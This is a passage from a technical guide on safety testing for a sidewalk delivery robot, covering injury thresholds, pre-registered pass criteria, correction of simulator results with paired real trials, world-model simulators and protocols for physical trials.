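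These views are compatible if the makers use near misses to compare two releases in the same scenario family, and don't convert them into a number of injuries. The conversion fails because most of the encounters that a measure flags can be harmless, even when the measure is fairly accurate. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* defines a measure's sensitivity as the share of dangerous situations that it flags, and its specificity as the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag. Suppose 10 of 10,000 encounters are dangerous, and a measure has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 9 of the dangerous encounters and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the encounters it flags are dangerous.

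Tracking errors add to the uncertainty. *HERMES* (2026), which predicts conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, cites a finding that automatically derived near-miss times were less reliable than those computed from ground-truth tracks. Post-encroachment time was generally more reliable than time to collision.

### How severe a contact is

A contact can be anything from a brushed coat to a fractured skull. Waymo separates them by estimating, for each simulated collision, the probability that someone suffers a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a medical scale called the Abbreviated Injury Scale. It counts the collision as a serious-injury event if that probability reaches a threshold:

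| Collision | Threshold for a serious-injury event |
|---|---|
| Between vehicles | 5% |
| With a child pedestrian | 1.5% |
| With any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist | 10% |

The threshold for children is lower because the injury data behind the estimates did not specifically account for age, and the lower part of a car is more likely to strike a child. Waymo uses these percentages to select which collisions to count, not as levels of risk it considers acceptable.

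Turning a probability into a yes or no discards information. Ten collisions with adult pedestrians, each with a 9% chance of serious injury, would cause 0.9 serious injuries on average but count as no events, while a single collision with a 10% chance would count as one event despite causing only 0.1 on average. A developer could also improve its score by making collisions only slightly gentler, reducing the chance of serious injury from 10% to 9%. Adding up the probabilities as well as counting the events would reveal both problems.

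Most of Waymo's injury data come from cars, which are much faster than the delivery robot. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, crashed a small mobility robot into dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. The child dummy was one metre tall and weighed 15 kg. At 3.1 metres per second, the 60 kg robot on its own gave the child a 32% risk of a serious chest injury. They found no significant risk of such an injury at the two lower speeds.

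A threshold for serious injuries alone might therefore let the delivery robot travel at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. But when the same machine carried a dummy passenger and weighed 133 kg, it gave an adult a 15% risk of a broken shin at that speed and an 8% risk at 1 metre per second. A broken shin counts as a moderate injury, so it would not appear in results that cover only serious ones. The delivery robot is much lighter and may do less damage, but its makers would need a separate threshold for moderate injuries to find out.

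The risk of injury depends on the pedestrian's speed as well as the robot's. Paez-Granados and Billard also built a computer model of head impacts, in which the risk of a skull fracture for children aged 3 to 12 reaches 5% at a closing speed of 1.41 metres per second. The delivery robot exceeds this at top speed even if the child is standing still. The crash test at 1.5 metres per second produced very low forces on the head. Makers who waited for both results before choosing a speed limit would be tempted to rely on the more reassuring crash test.

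Slowing down doesn't remove the danger of falls. Hitting the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury in 7 of the 14 trials with the child and in 1 of the 3 in which the adult fell. The risk was similar at low and high speeds, so the makers should count falls separately from contacts.

For robots that work beside people in factories, engineers use limits on contact force. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, gives these limits for a robot that traps part of the body:

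| Body region | Force limit |
|---|---|
| Face | 65 newtons |
| Abdomen | 110 newtons |
| Chest | 140 newtons |
| Hands and fingers | 140 newtons |

65 newtons is about the weight of a 6.6 kg bag. A brief bump to the body may reach twice the limit, but the guidance doesn't allow this for the face or skull. Engineers measure the force with a fixed device whose spring imitates the stiffness of the body. They also measure the pressure, because a sharp edge can hurt at a low force, and the robot fails if it exceeds either limit.

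The pressure limits come from a study in which 100 people reported when pressure began to hurt. The limits are set at the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a literature review and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

These limits are poorly suited to pavements. The guidance excludes service and household robots, and it calls for engineers to design the workplace so that robots don't touch anyone's head. The delivery robot's makers can't rule out head contact on a pavement, where a small child's head may be level with the robot. Collision forces can also far exceed the limits. In the chest test at 3.1 metres per second, the 60 kg robot hit the child with 1,260 newtons, four and a half times the factory limit for a brief bump to the chest.

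Better-suited limits may be coming. ISO, the international standards body, has a final draft of a new safety standard for service robots that addresses physical contact with people. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* reports that work on new contact thresholds began in June 2025. An ISO draft for humanoids and other robots that balance actively covers only industrial settings.

### A ceiling on totals and a test for single events

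ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) is a standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving on motorways and similar roads. Kusano and colleagues explain that it offers two kinds of threshold. One limits how often a hazardous behaviour may occur, such as once in a given number of hours. The other requires the vehicle to prevent any accident that a reference model, such as the attentive driver NIEON, would have prevented.

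A ceiling applies to totals because a single event has no rate. Suppose the makers allow one contact per 1,000 hours. A robot with three contacts in 10,000 hours passes easily. But if in one of the three the robot drove at full speed into a person sitting on a bench in plain view, the total would hide an alarming fault. The makers can use a reference model to judge that event on its own, because any attentive courier would have avoided the bench.

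The model has the opposite weakness. If the robot works outside a school where children keep running into it, a courier may not have been able to avoid any of those contacts either. The robot would then pass every comparison and still hurt too many children. But it would exceed the ceiling, and the makers might then decide to keep it away when the school day ends.

To use a ceiling in scenario tests, the makers have to convert a rate per hour into a share of test cases. Myers and Saigol divide the tolerable rate by the exposure:

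acceptable share of cases = tolerable events per hour / encounters per hour

If the makers tolerate one contact per 1,000 hours from the parked-van family, and the robot meets that conflict twice an hour, the acceptable share of test cases ending in contact is 0.001/2, or 1 in 2,000. This threshold holds only if the test cases are as varied as real encounters.

The formula has a loophole because Myers and Saigol apply the tolerable rate to each scenario family separately. If the makers split the parked-van family into vans and lorries, each met once an hour, the acceptable share for each rises to 1 in 1,000. The robot is then allowed twice as many contacts in total, although nothing on the street has changed. The makers can prevent this by first setting a limit for the whole service and then dividing it among the families.

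Myers and Saigol set thresholds for events of a given severity or worse. If a threshold limited only lost safety margins, a vehicle about to fail could pass by having a collision instead, because the collision would count in a different category.

### When a good total hides a bad family

Suppose the makers test two scenario families with 2,000 cases each. In one, a car backs out of a driveway across the pavement. In the other, a child runs into the robot's path.

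| Family | Robot's collisions | Comparator's collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaving a driveway | 20 | 100 |
| Child running out | 90 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 150 |

The robot has 27% fewer collisions than the comparator overall, but 80% more with children. If the two had the same collision rate with children, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

The total also depends on how many cases of each kind the makers chose to run. With 1,000 driveway cases and 3,000 child cases, and the same collision rates, the robot would have 145 collisions and the comparator 125. The robot would now have more collisions than the comparator instead of fewer, even though its behaviour had not changed. Weighting the families by how often they occur in service would stop the result from depending on the makers' choice, but if driveway conflicts are more common, it would make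 the problem with children even harder to see.

The makers should therefore set a threshold for each family and require the robot to meet all of them, so that a strong result in one family cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Waymo does this with its 35 groups of scenarios.

Setting a separate threshold for each family of cases makes an acceptable robot more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 35 independent families, it has an 83% chance of failing at least one. Developers may respond by merging families until the failures disappear, but then good results in one family can again mask bad results in another. It is better to reduce the chance of a false alarm in each family, for example by running more cases, and never to combine families in which different people could get hurt, such as those involving children and those involving cars.

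### Where the number comes from

An EU regulation on automated vehicles leaves manufacturers to choose the threshold, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core*. The main safety standards for cars don't help much, because they describe how to reduce risk but not how much risk is acceptable. That worked while a human driver could override the system, since the driver's ability served as the benchmark.

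A threshold of zero risk is not usable. Nolte and colleagues point out that parts of Germany's rules seem to require that automated vehicles endanger nobody, which would effectively ban them. There are three common ways to justify a higher threshold, and they can give different results for the same robot.

**As low as reasonably practicable** means reducing the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose the delivery robot has 4 contacts per 1,000 trips, and slowing down near shops would halve that at little cost. The threshold should then be 2, even if couriers have 10. The same reasoning applies to severity. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, rubber surfaces lowered a standard head injury score by up to 93%, so makers who left the robot's front hard would need a good reason. The principle's weakness is that makers usually know most about the costs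 and have an interest in overstating them.

An **"at least as good as today"** standard would set the threshold at the couriers' 10 contacts. This is easy to explain, but "today" can mean the performance of an average person or a careful one. The UK act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Germany's rules are inconsistent, since one passage accepts the usual risk of local traffic and another calls for evidence that automated vehicles are safer than human-driven ones.

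**Positive risk balance** requires the service to prevent more harm than it causes, counting any van crashes it avoids. Like the comparison with no robot, it can hide who bears the harm. In the masking example, the robot has 40 fewer collisions in total, so it would pass on a simple count despite doing worse with children.

Positive risk balance is a reasonable condition for having the service at all, but it can't replace the thresholds for each family. For those thresholds, "at least as good as a careful person" is a sensible upper limit on risk, and makers should go lower wherever they can do so cheaply. Myers and Saigol think regulators should set the required levels after hearing from those affected. For a pavement robot, those affected would include people who will never order a delivery.

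### Fixing the threshold, and what to do when the robot just misses it

Suppose an unsafe robot has a 20% chance of passing each of six independent metrics by luck. If its makers name one metric in advance, the robot has a 20% chance of passing. If they can choose the metric after the tests, the robot only has to pass at least one of the six, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. This can happen without dishonesty, because after months of work a team can easily persuade itself that the metric the robot passed was the important one.

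Software makes it even easier to change the criteria. Myers and Saigol's system stores the data from each run, so testers can apply new criteria without running the scenarios again. This helps correct mistakes, but it also lets a developer try many thresholds in an afternoon.

Before testing, the makers should write down the metrics, exclusions, scenario families, thresholds, number of cases, and what they will do if a result is close to a threshold. They should give a dated copy to someone outside the team before testing starts.

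Take the family with running children, where the comparator hit the child in 50 of 2,000 cases. Assume for simplicity that this 2.5% is its exact collision rate. A robot with the same rate would typically score within about seven of 50, so a score of 48 is little better evidence than a score of 52. With the usual 5% chance of error, the results fall into three ranges:

| Robot's collisions in 2,000 cases | Conclusion |
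|---|---|
| 38 or fewer | Better than the comparator |
| 39 to 62 | Undecided |
| 63 or more | Worse than the comparator |

The undecided range can be very wide for rare events. In an example from Myers and Saigol, the limit is one severe collision in 10 million runs. A vehicle exactly at that limit would have a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a severe collision, so even a perfect record over that many runs can't show that a vehicle meets the limit. It would also have an 8% chance of three or more, so two or even three severe collisions can't show that a vehicle fails.

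When a result falls in the undecided range, whether the robot moves to the next stage depends on who bears the burden of proof. It stays at its current stage if its makers have to show that it is safe, but moves on if a critic has to show that it is dangerous. In the second case, the less the makers test the robot, the more easily it moves on. The makers should bear the burden when a robot is about to meet people who never agreed to take part.

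A robot that narrowly fails a test may pass a rerun by chance, so repeating the test until it passes is not a solution. When Waymo repeated its evaluation about ten times with identical software, the collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group, or up to six collisions in a group of 400. More testing is fine if the testers specified in advance how many cases to add and how to combine the results.

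The makers could also fix the fault or keep the robot away from schools. Either change creates a new claim, which they would have to test on new scenarios. If they conclude that the threshold was wrong, they can record why and change it for the next test, but the robot has still failed this one.

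## Checking that simulation results carry over to the real robot

If the delivery robot meets every threshold in simulation, that shows only that it works in the simulator. To find out how far the results carry over to a pavement, its makers need paired trials, running the same situation once in simulation and once on the physical robot. These trials measure the sim-to-real gap and sometimes let the makers correct for it.

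### Where the gap comes from

Differences in sensing can be the largest source of error when simulation results are carried over to a real robot. *POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues) turned short videos of real rooms into simulated rooms for testing robot arms. Slight differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects considerably changed how well the policies did, though a person might not notice them. When the team tested visual and physical differences separately, the visual ones appeared to cause most of the error.

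Contact is hard to simulate because the equations of motion change abruptly whenever two objects start or stop touching. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a study which found that every existing method of simulating contact sacrifices some accuracy, robustness or efficiency. Simulated objects can also sink slightly into each other, to a depth that depends on the softness chosen for them. For the delivery robot, such errors matter most when a wheel climbs a kerb or the bumper hits someone's shin.

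A simulator that leaves out delays will underestimate the robot's stopping distance. It may give the policy each camera image instantly, but the physical robot needs time to process the image and apply the brakes. At 1.5 metres per second, 0.2 seconds of missing delay adds 30 cm to the stopping distance. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² on wet paving, it needs 86 cm to stop instead of the simulated 56 cm.

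Simulations can misrepresent people in more ways than they can a camera or a brake. In the simplest simulations, people follow a fixed path whatever the robot does. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared driving simulations of this kind with ones in which other road users react. For one near-miss measure at junctions, how often the time to collision fell below a second, the correlation between the two was only about 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Both sets of road users were simulated, so the comparison doesn't show how much either differs from real people.

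The makers can separate some of these sources by testing one part at a time. To isolate sensing, they can give the policy matching real and simulated images and compare its steering commands. To isolate the physics, they can send the same motor commands to the real and simulated robots without the policy. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026) describes running this second check on each simulated scene. Neither check covers people's reactions, which the makers would have to film on real pavements.

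### Ranking policies, predicting rates and reproducing failures

Developers use simulators to decide which policy is better, predict how often a policy will succeed, and find out how it will fail. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of simulators for testing robots, examines whether simulated scores rank policies in the same order as real tests, predict real success, and show the same risk profile. A simulator can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

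The usual measure of ranking is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot-arm policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a physical arm. With changed lighting and blurred images, GR00T N1.7 performed best on the real arm but ranked fourth in VLA-Arena, one of the simulators. The five policies' ranks in VLA-Arena and on the real arm differed by 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of exactly 0. With reworded instructions instead, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real arm, so a developer who checked only that condition would have trusted the simulator too much when lighting and image quality changed.

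With so few policies, a good score can also be luck. A random ordering of five policies reaches a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

Checking whether a simulator reproduces the real robot's failures requires a different test. Unfamiliar objects hurt the real arm's performance more than rearranged ones did, but in VLA-Arena the order was reversed. A team that relied on this simulator might have spent months working on rearranged objects, which were the smaller problem on the real arm.

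*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives more encouraging examples. In one simulated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good evidence that the simulator can reveal real faults. To learn how many faults it misses, the team would also have to check whether the physical robot's failures appear in simulation.

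### Why a good ranking doesn't justify a threshold

Suppose the delivery robot's makers compare three releases:

| Release | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% |
| B | 97% | 90% |
| C | 95% | 80% |

The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but if the threshold is 95%, all three releases pass in simulation and only A passes on the pavement. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the success rates, so it can be perfect even if the simulator inflates every one of them. The more common Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, has the same weakness. It doesn't change if the simulator halves every success rate or adds ten points to each.

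When Jain and colleagues randomly varied the friction, the objects' mass and the robot controller's settings in simulation, all the policies did worse, but their scores still correlated with their scores on the real robot at 0.76 or higher. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, by contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some were good on the real robot and others poor.

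World Labs argues that a simulation can be useful without matching real success rates exactly, as long as it leads to the same decisions. That is reasonable for choosing which version to test next. But deciding whether a robot succeeds often enough to go among the public requires an accurate success rate, so the makers have to correct the simulated rate if it differs from the real one.

### SureSim's correction

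Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a way to make that correction. Their method, SureSim, combines many simulated runs with a smaller number of real ones. The testers draw a large sample of situations from those the robot will face and run all of them in simulation. They then choose some at random and run those on the physical robot too. The estimate is:

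real success rate ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

The second term is the correction, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier.

Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 97% of a very large number of simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 90 times on the pavement and 96 times in simulation. The correction is 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06, so the corrected estimate is 0.97 − 0.06 = 0.91. This is slightly higher than the 0.90 from the real trials alone, because the simulated results suggest that the 100 paired situations were a little harder than average.

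Let Y be the real score in a situation and f the simulated score. The estimate's expected value is E[f] + E[Y − f] = E[Y], the true average real score, however inaccurate the simulator is. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference and also use it in astronomy, where people classify a small number of galaxies and use the results to correct a computer's classification of many more.

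SureSim also calculates a confidence interval, which is valid for any number of trials if scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1, the situations are independent draws from the same population, and the testers choose the paired ones at random. If the makers run their real trials only on quiet, dry mornings, the correction will be right for those conditions but not necessarily for others.

### When simulation helps, and when it doesn't

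An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With a very large simulated set, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences, whose variance is:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 × ρ × sd(Y) × sd(f)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same trials, and sd is the standard deviation. Simulation helps only if this variance is smaller than Var(Y), the variance of the real trials alone. Rearranging gives:

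ρ > sd(f) / (2 × sd(Y))

In the example, sd(Y) is √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.30 and sd(f) is √(0.96 × 0.04) = 0.196. The correlation between paired outcomes must therefore exceed 0.196/(2 × 0.30), or about 0.33.

The robot failed four times in simulation and ten times on the pavement. Whether the simulator helps depends on how many of its four failures occurred in situations where the real robot failed too:

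| Simulated failures that match a real one | Correlation | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.61 | ±4.7 points |
| 3 of 4 | 0.44 | ±5.4 points |
| 2 of 4 | 0.27 | ±6.1 points |
| 0 of 4 | −0.07 | ±7.2 points |

The 100 real trials alone give a margin of ±5.9 points. If only two failures match, the makers would get a more precise answer by ignoring the simulator, even though its overall success rate is the same in every row.

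Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a physical robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and added more than 2,000 simulated objects from an existing collection. They evaluated two policies. One was trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects. The other, π0, was a general-purpose policy that they trained further on seven objects. They gave partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp, so the scores below are not success rates.

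| Test, with 60 paired trials | Real score | Simulated score in the same trials | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | None |

The savings are the extra real trials the researchers would have needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation. In the second test, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulated runs, because the 60 paired trials limited its precision.

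In the third test, the researchers left out the hardest starting position, and the real robot then did almost everything right. The few simulated failures did not match the few real ones, so the variance of the paired differences was 0.029, about twice the variance of the real scores (0.014). This is awkward for safety testing, because a robot nearly ready for the public should also fail rarely.

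Individual outcomes are hard to match even in a good simulator, because the same robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting position. To reduce this noise, the researchers averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one, and used the same random seed in the simulated and real runs.

The experiments also show how easily the assumptions can fail. In the second test, π0 scored 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but only 0.772 on the additional ones. The formula therefore gives about 0.78, although the robot scored 0.825 in the real trials. If the additional objects were harder than the physical ones, the drop reflects the choice of objects rather than the robot's ability. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a large collection of physical objects with matching 3D models.

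A saving of 20–25% is useful, but it does not make it practical to measure how often rare injuries occur. Suppose the real and simulated robots agree in all 100 paired trials. By the rule of three, they could still disagree in up to about 3% of situations. The makers therefore could not use those trials to confirm a contact rate of 1 in 10,000, no matter how many simulated runs they added.

### Giving the simulator less weight

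SureSim applies the whole correction even when the simulator is a poor guide. Luo and colleagues use an older statistical technique, control variates, which adjusts how much the simulator counts:

estimate = average of (real − β × simulated) in the paired trials + β × average of the additional simulated runs

With β = 0, the testers ignore the simulator, and with β = 1 they apply the full correction. The best value depends on how closely paired outcomes agree. In the delivery robot example with only two matching failures, β would be about 0.42 and the estimate would be 0.904, with a margin of ±5.7 points. That is slightly narrower than the ±5.9 from real trials alone.

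With n paired trials and k additional simulated runs, the best β multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n). A correlation of 0.5 can reduce the variance by at most 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 by at most 81%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For junctions, they had 138 real episodes paired with simulations, plus 781 additional simulated episodes. The closest distance to another vehicle in the real episodes correlated at 0.995 with the same distance in simulation. Adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, and they calculate that matching this precision with real episodes alone would have taken 807 of them. The correlation may be so high partly because each simulation started from a recording of the real scene, with the other vehicles already in the right places.

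The result was much weaker for a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 paired trials, and the correlation with simulation was only 0.07. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could not also be used in the estimate, so its variance fell by only about 6%. Luo and colleagues equate this to 38% more real trials, but 6% seems closer because variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials.

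Control variates have two drawbacks for safety decisions. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose true average they knew. As they added simulated runs, some of its confidence intervals missed that average more often than they should have. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages, not the rare, severe outcomes that matter most for safety.

Developers don't always have pairs, because most of their real data may come from older releases or other cities. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) uses such data to train a model that predicts real results, then corrects its predictions with real trials of the current robot. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. These data improve only the predictions, so developers still need real trials from the place where the robot will work.

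### Testing robots in generated video

Since 2025, many researchers have tested robots in learned world models. A world model is a neural network that takes a scene and the robot's next action and generates video of the result. The robot's policy responds to that video as if it came from a camera, and the cycle repeats. Researchers don't have to build each object or specify its friction, but the accuracy of the simulated physics depends on what the network has learned.

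Several world models rank policies well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents one trained on failures as well as successes. Its predicted success rates for six policies correlated with the real ones at 0.983, based on 90 matched sessions per policy. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies, and the agreement improved with more trials.

The correlation between simulated and real results varies a lot between models. In *ProWorld* (2026), the new model's correlation with real success rates was 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports that also training the model on the physical state of the scene raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. Most of the gain came from two of the four tasks.

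Even the good correlations leave room for large errors in the success rate itself. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is:

predicted rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5 points

A policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would score about 27%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. *PrimeSim* (2026) gives a more extreme example, although it compares world models with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. One model had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, scoring all three below 70% when their true rates were 79%, 82% and 85%. The model that *PrimeSim* introduces was within 7 points of the true rate for every policy.

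It is hard to predict whether a simulator will overestimate or underestimate a robot's success rate. Google DeepMind's simulator gave success rates that were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores than on the real robot. One cause of inflated scores is that a world model may show a successful result after a failed grasp. *DreamTrue* (2026) found this in its baseline model, and reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points by training the model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully. It measured this error against a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

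These correlations also measure something different from the 0.33 needed in the delivery robot example. They mostly compare average success rates across several policies or tasks, whereas SureSim needs simulated and real results to agree on individual trials of one policy. A world model could rank six policies perfectly without being able to predict which trials of a given policy will fail.

Scoring is another source of error. In the test with 90 matched sessions, the language model GPT-5 scored each attempt as a success or failure from the generated video. Google DeepMind used human judges, but its runs lasted only eight seconds each, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

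### World models that rarely generate a collision

A world model can be reliable in ordinary situations and still fail in dangerous ones. Driving datasets contain very few collisions, because crashes are rare and the drivers who collect the data usually avoid them, so the dangerous situations recorded nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested what models learn from this. The researchers took dashcam footage of 100 real crashes, stopped it shortly before impact and had each model generate the rest. They gave each model the recorded path of the car with the camera, but not what other road users would do.

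Starting from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. In most of the other videos, the car left its recorded path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In some, the other vehicle swerved or vanished.

The researchers then trained a new model on ordinary driving and thousands of clips of real crashes. It generated a collision in 86% of the same scenes. It also generated collisions in 8% of 50 similar-looking clips in which nothing went wrong, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

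The new model is far better at recognising danger, but it would still be a poor way to measure a collision rate. If a test set had the same error rates, the results would look like this:

| True collision rate | Rate measured with Vista | Rate measured with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 15.8% |

A tenfold increase in the crash rate would be almost undetectable with Vista. The new model would show the increase clearly, but it would also make a robot with a true crash rate of 1% appear to crash nearly nine times as often as it does.

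In six trials, the researchers also moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a real van and used each model to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model led to braking at every decision point, compared with only 30% for Vista. Before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking 10% of the time and Vista never did.

The delivery robot's makers could run a similar check before using any world model for the parked-van family. They would film a child-sized dummy rolling into the robot's path, stop each video just before contact, and count how often the model's continuation shows the impact. A model that makes the dummy vanish instead would leave out collisions and make the robot look safer than it is.

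### Accepting a simulator for one purpose

The makers should accept a simulator for a named purpose within a named scenario family, and write down beforehand what would make them stop using it:

| Purpose | Evidence for acceptance | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which release to try next | Several releases, including a deliberately worsened one, come out in the same order on the real robot | A release that won in simulation does clearly worse on the robot |
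| Estimating a success rate | Random paired trials show a small enough gap, or a correction that narrows the margin | New pairs disagree more often than the makers allowed |
| Looking for failures | Real failures reappear in simulation, and simulated ones reappear with dummies | The simulator cannot reproduce a new real failure |

The last row needs both checks because an adaptive search for failures will also find faults in the simulator. *R2S-Eval* (2026), a method for testing robot arms in simulation, adds two general checks. The scores should stabilise as runs accumulate, and they should agree with human judgement.

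The makers fix the versions of the simulator and the policy, and set the largest gap they will accept between simulated and real results. They then run new paired trials, separate from any used to tune the simulator. Badithela and colleagues adjusted their simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation. This is harmless when random paired trials correct the simulated score, but misleading if someone takes that score as a direct measure of real performance.

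Suppose the makers will use the simulated success rate directly only if it is within 3 points of the real one. In the worked example, the measured gap is 6 points. Even if all four simulated failures match real ones, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points, so the simulator fails this test. The makers could still use it with the correction if at least three of the four failures match.

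The makers need to keep checking the simulator after they accept it. If the real and simulated outcomes originally differed in 6% of pairs, the makers could run 20 new pairs each month and withdraw acceptance if four or more differ. A simulator that is as good as before would fail this check in about 3% of months. If disagreement rose to 20%, the makers would have a 59% chance of noticing the change in the first month and an 83% chance within two.

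Acceptance should be suspended, without waiting for new data, after changes such as a new camera, different tyres, an update to the physics software or a new model of how pedestrians move. It should also be suspended when the policy changes, because the new policy may depend on details that the simulator gets wrong and that the old one ignored.

When the makers withdraw acceptance, they also have to review every decision that relied on the simulator for that purpose. Results from real trials still stand. But if the robot passed the parked-van threshold only because of simulated runs, that pass is no longer valid, and the makers need to either repair the simulator and run new pairs or test the family on the physical robot.

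## Testing the physical robot before it meets the public

The delivery robot's makers can run the parked-van conflict a million times in a simulator, but they might get only a dozen trials an hour in a closed test yard, because after each run someone has to wheel the dummy back, wet the paving again and return the robot to its starting mark. With so few trials, a careless reset or a generous score can change the result, so the makers need a strict protocol and a realistic idea of what a few hundred trials can show.

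### A protocol for physical trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a Toyota Research Institute study of robot arms, has one of the most careful protocols. It compared policies trained on hundreds of tasks with policies trained on just one. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple. The researchers ran 50 physical trials and usually 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and condition, and analysed 1,800 physical and over 47,000 simulated trials in total.

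The team ran the physical trials in bundles. Within each bundle, they tested every policy once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement of objects. If one policy had run all morning and another all afternoon, a change in the light could have looked like a difference in skill. The person running the robot didn't know which policy was in control. The delivery robot's makers could mix the new release, the previous release and a hand-written controller in the same way. Whoever holds the stop button should not know which is running either, because someone who distrusts the new release may stop it sooner.

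To make resets consistent, the Toyota team overlaid a picture of the intended scene on the live camera image, and the operator moved the objects until the two matched. In a test yard, painted marks and a tape measure would serve much the same purpose. The makers should log each reset, along with the battery level and the state of the paving. They should also log every abandoned run and the reason for abandoning it, because testers may be tempted to call a run invalid after the robot has hit the dummy.

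Written success rules need a time limit. The Toyota robot turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, although simulation should have been easier. One likely reason is that the simulator stopped at a fixed time, while the human operator decided when to end a physical run. When the team cut off the physical runs at the simulator's time limit, their success rate was about as low as in simulation.

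People also make mistakes when they score runs. The Toyota operators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other staff rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success scores. That hardly matters when the policies succeed about half the time, but it could obscure a failure rate of 1%. The delivery robot's makers should have two people score every run from video and fit the dummy with a contact sensor.

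Freezing the software means keeping everything that can affect the robot's behaviour unchanged, including the policy, controller settings and camera software, and logging the version with every run. The Toyota team discovered only after its tests that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect in a smaller simulated experiment, where the corrected policy did about as well as the original in ordinary conditions and better in unfamiliar ones. That was reasonable for a research paper, but a corrected delivery robot would be a new version that had not been through physical trials.

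The makers' report should contain more than a success rate. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends describing the test conditions, using several metrics, analysing the results statistically and explaining how the robot failed. Explaining the failures can matter most for safety, because two robots with the same number of failures need different repairs if one stops too early and the other doesn't stop.

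### How many trials are enough

When a policy succeeds about half the time, 50 trials measure its success rate to within about 14 percentage points, and 200 trials to within about 7. Two such policies with 50 trials each have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Many studies use fewer trials than this. The Toyota team warns that the results in many robotics papers may be mostly statistical noise because the tests were too small to detect real differences.

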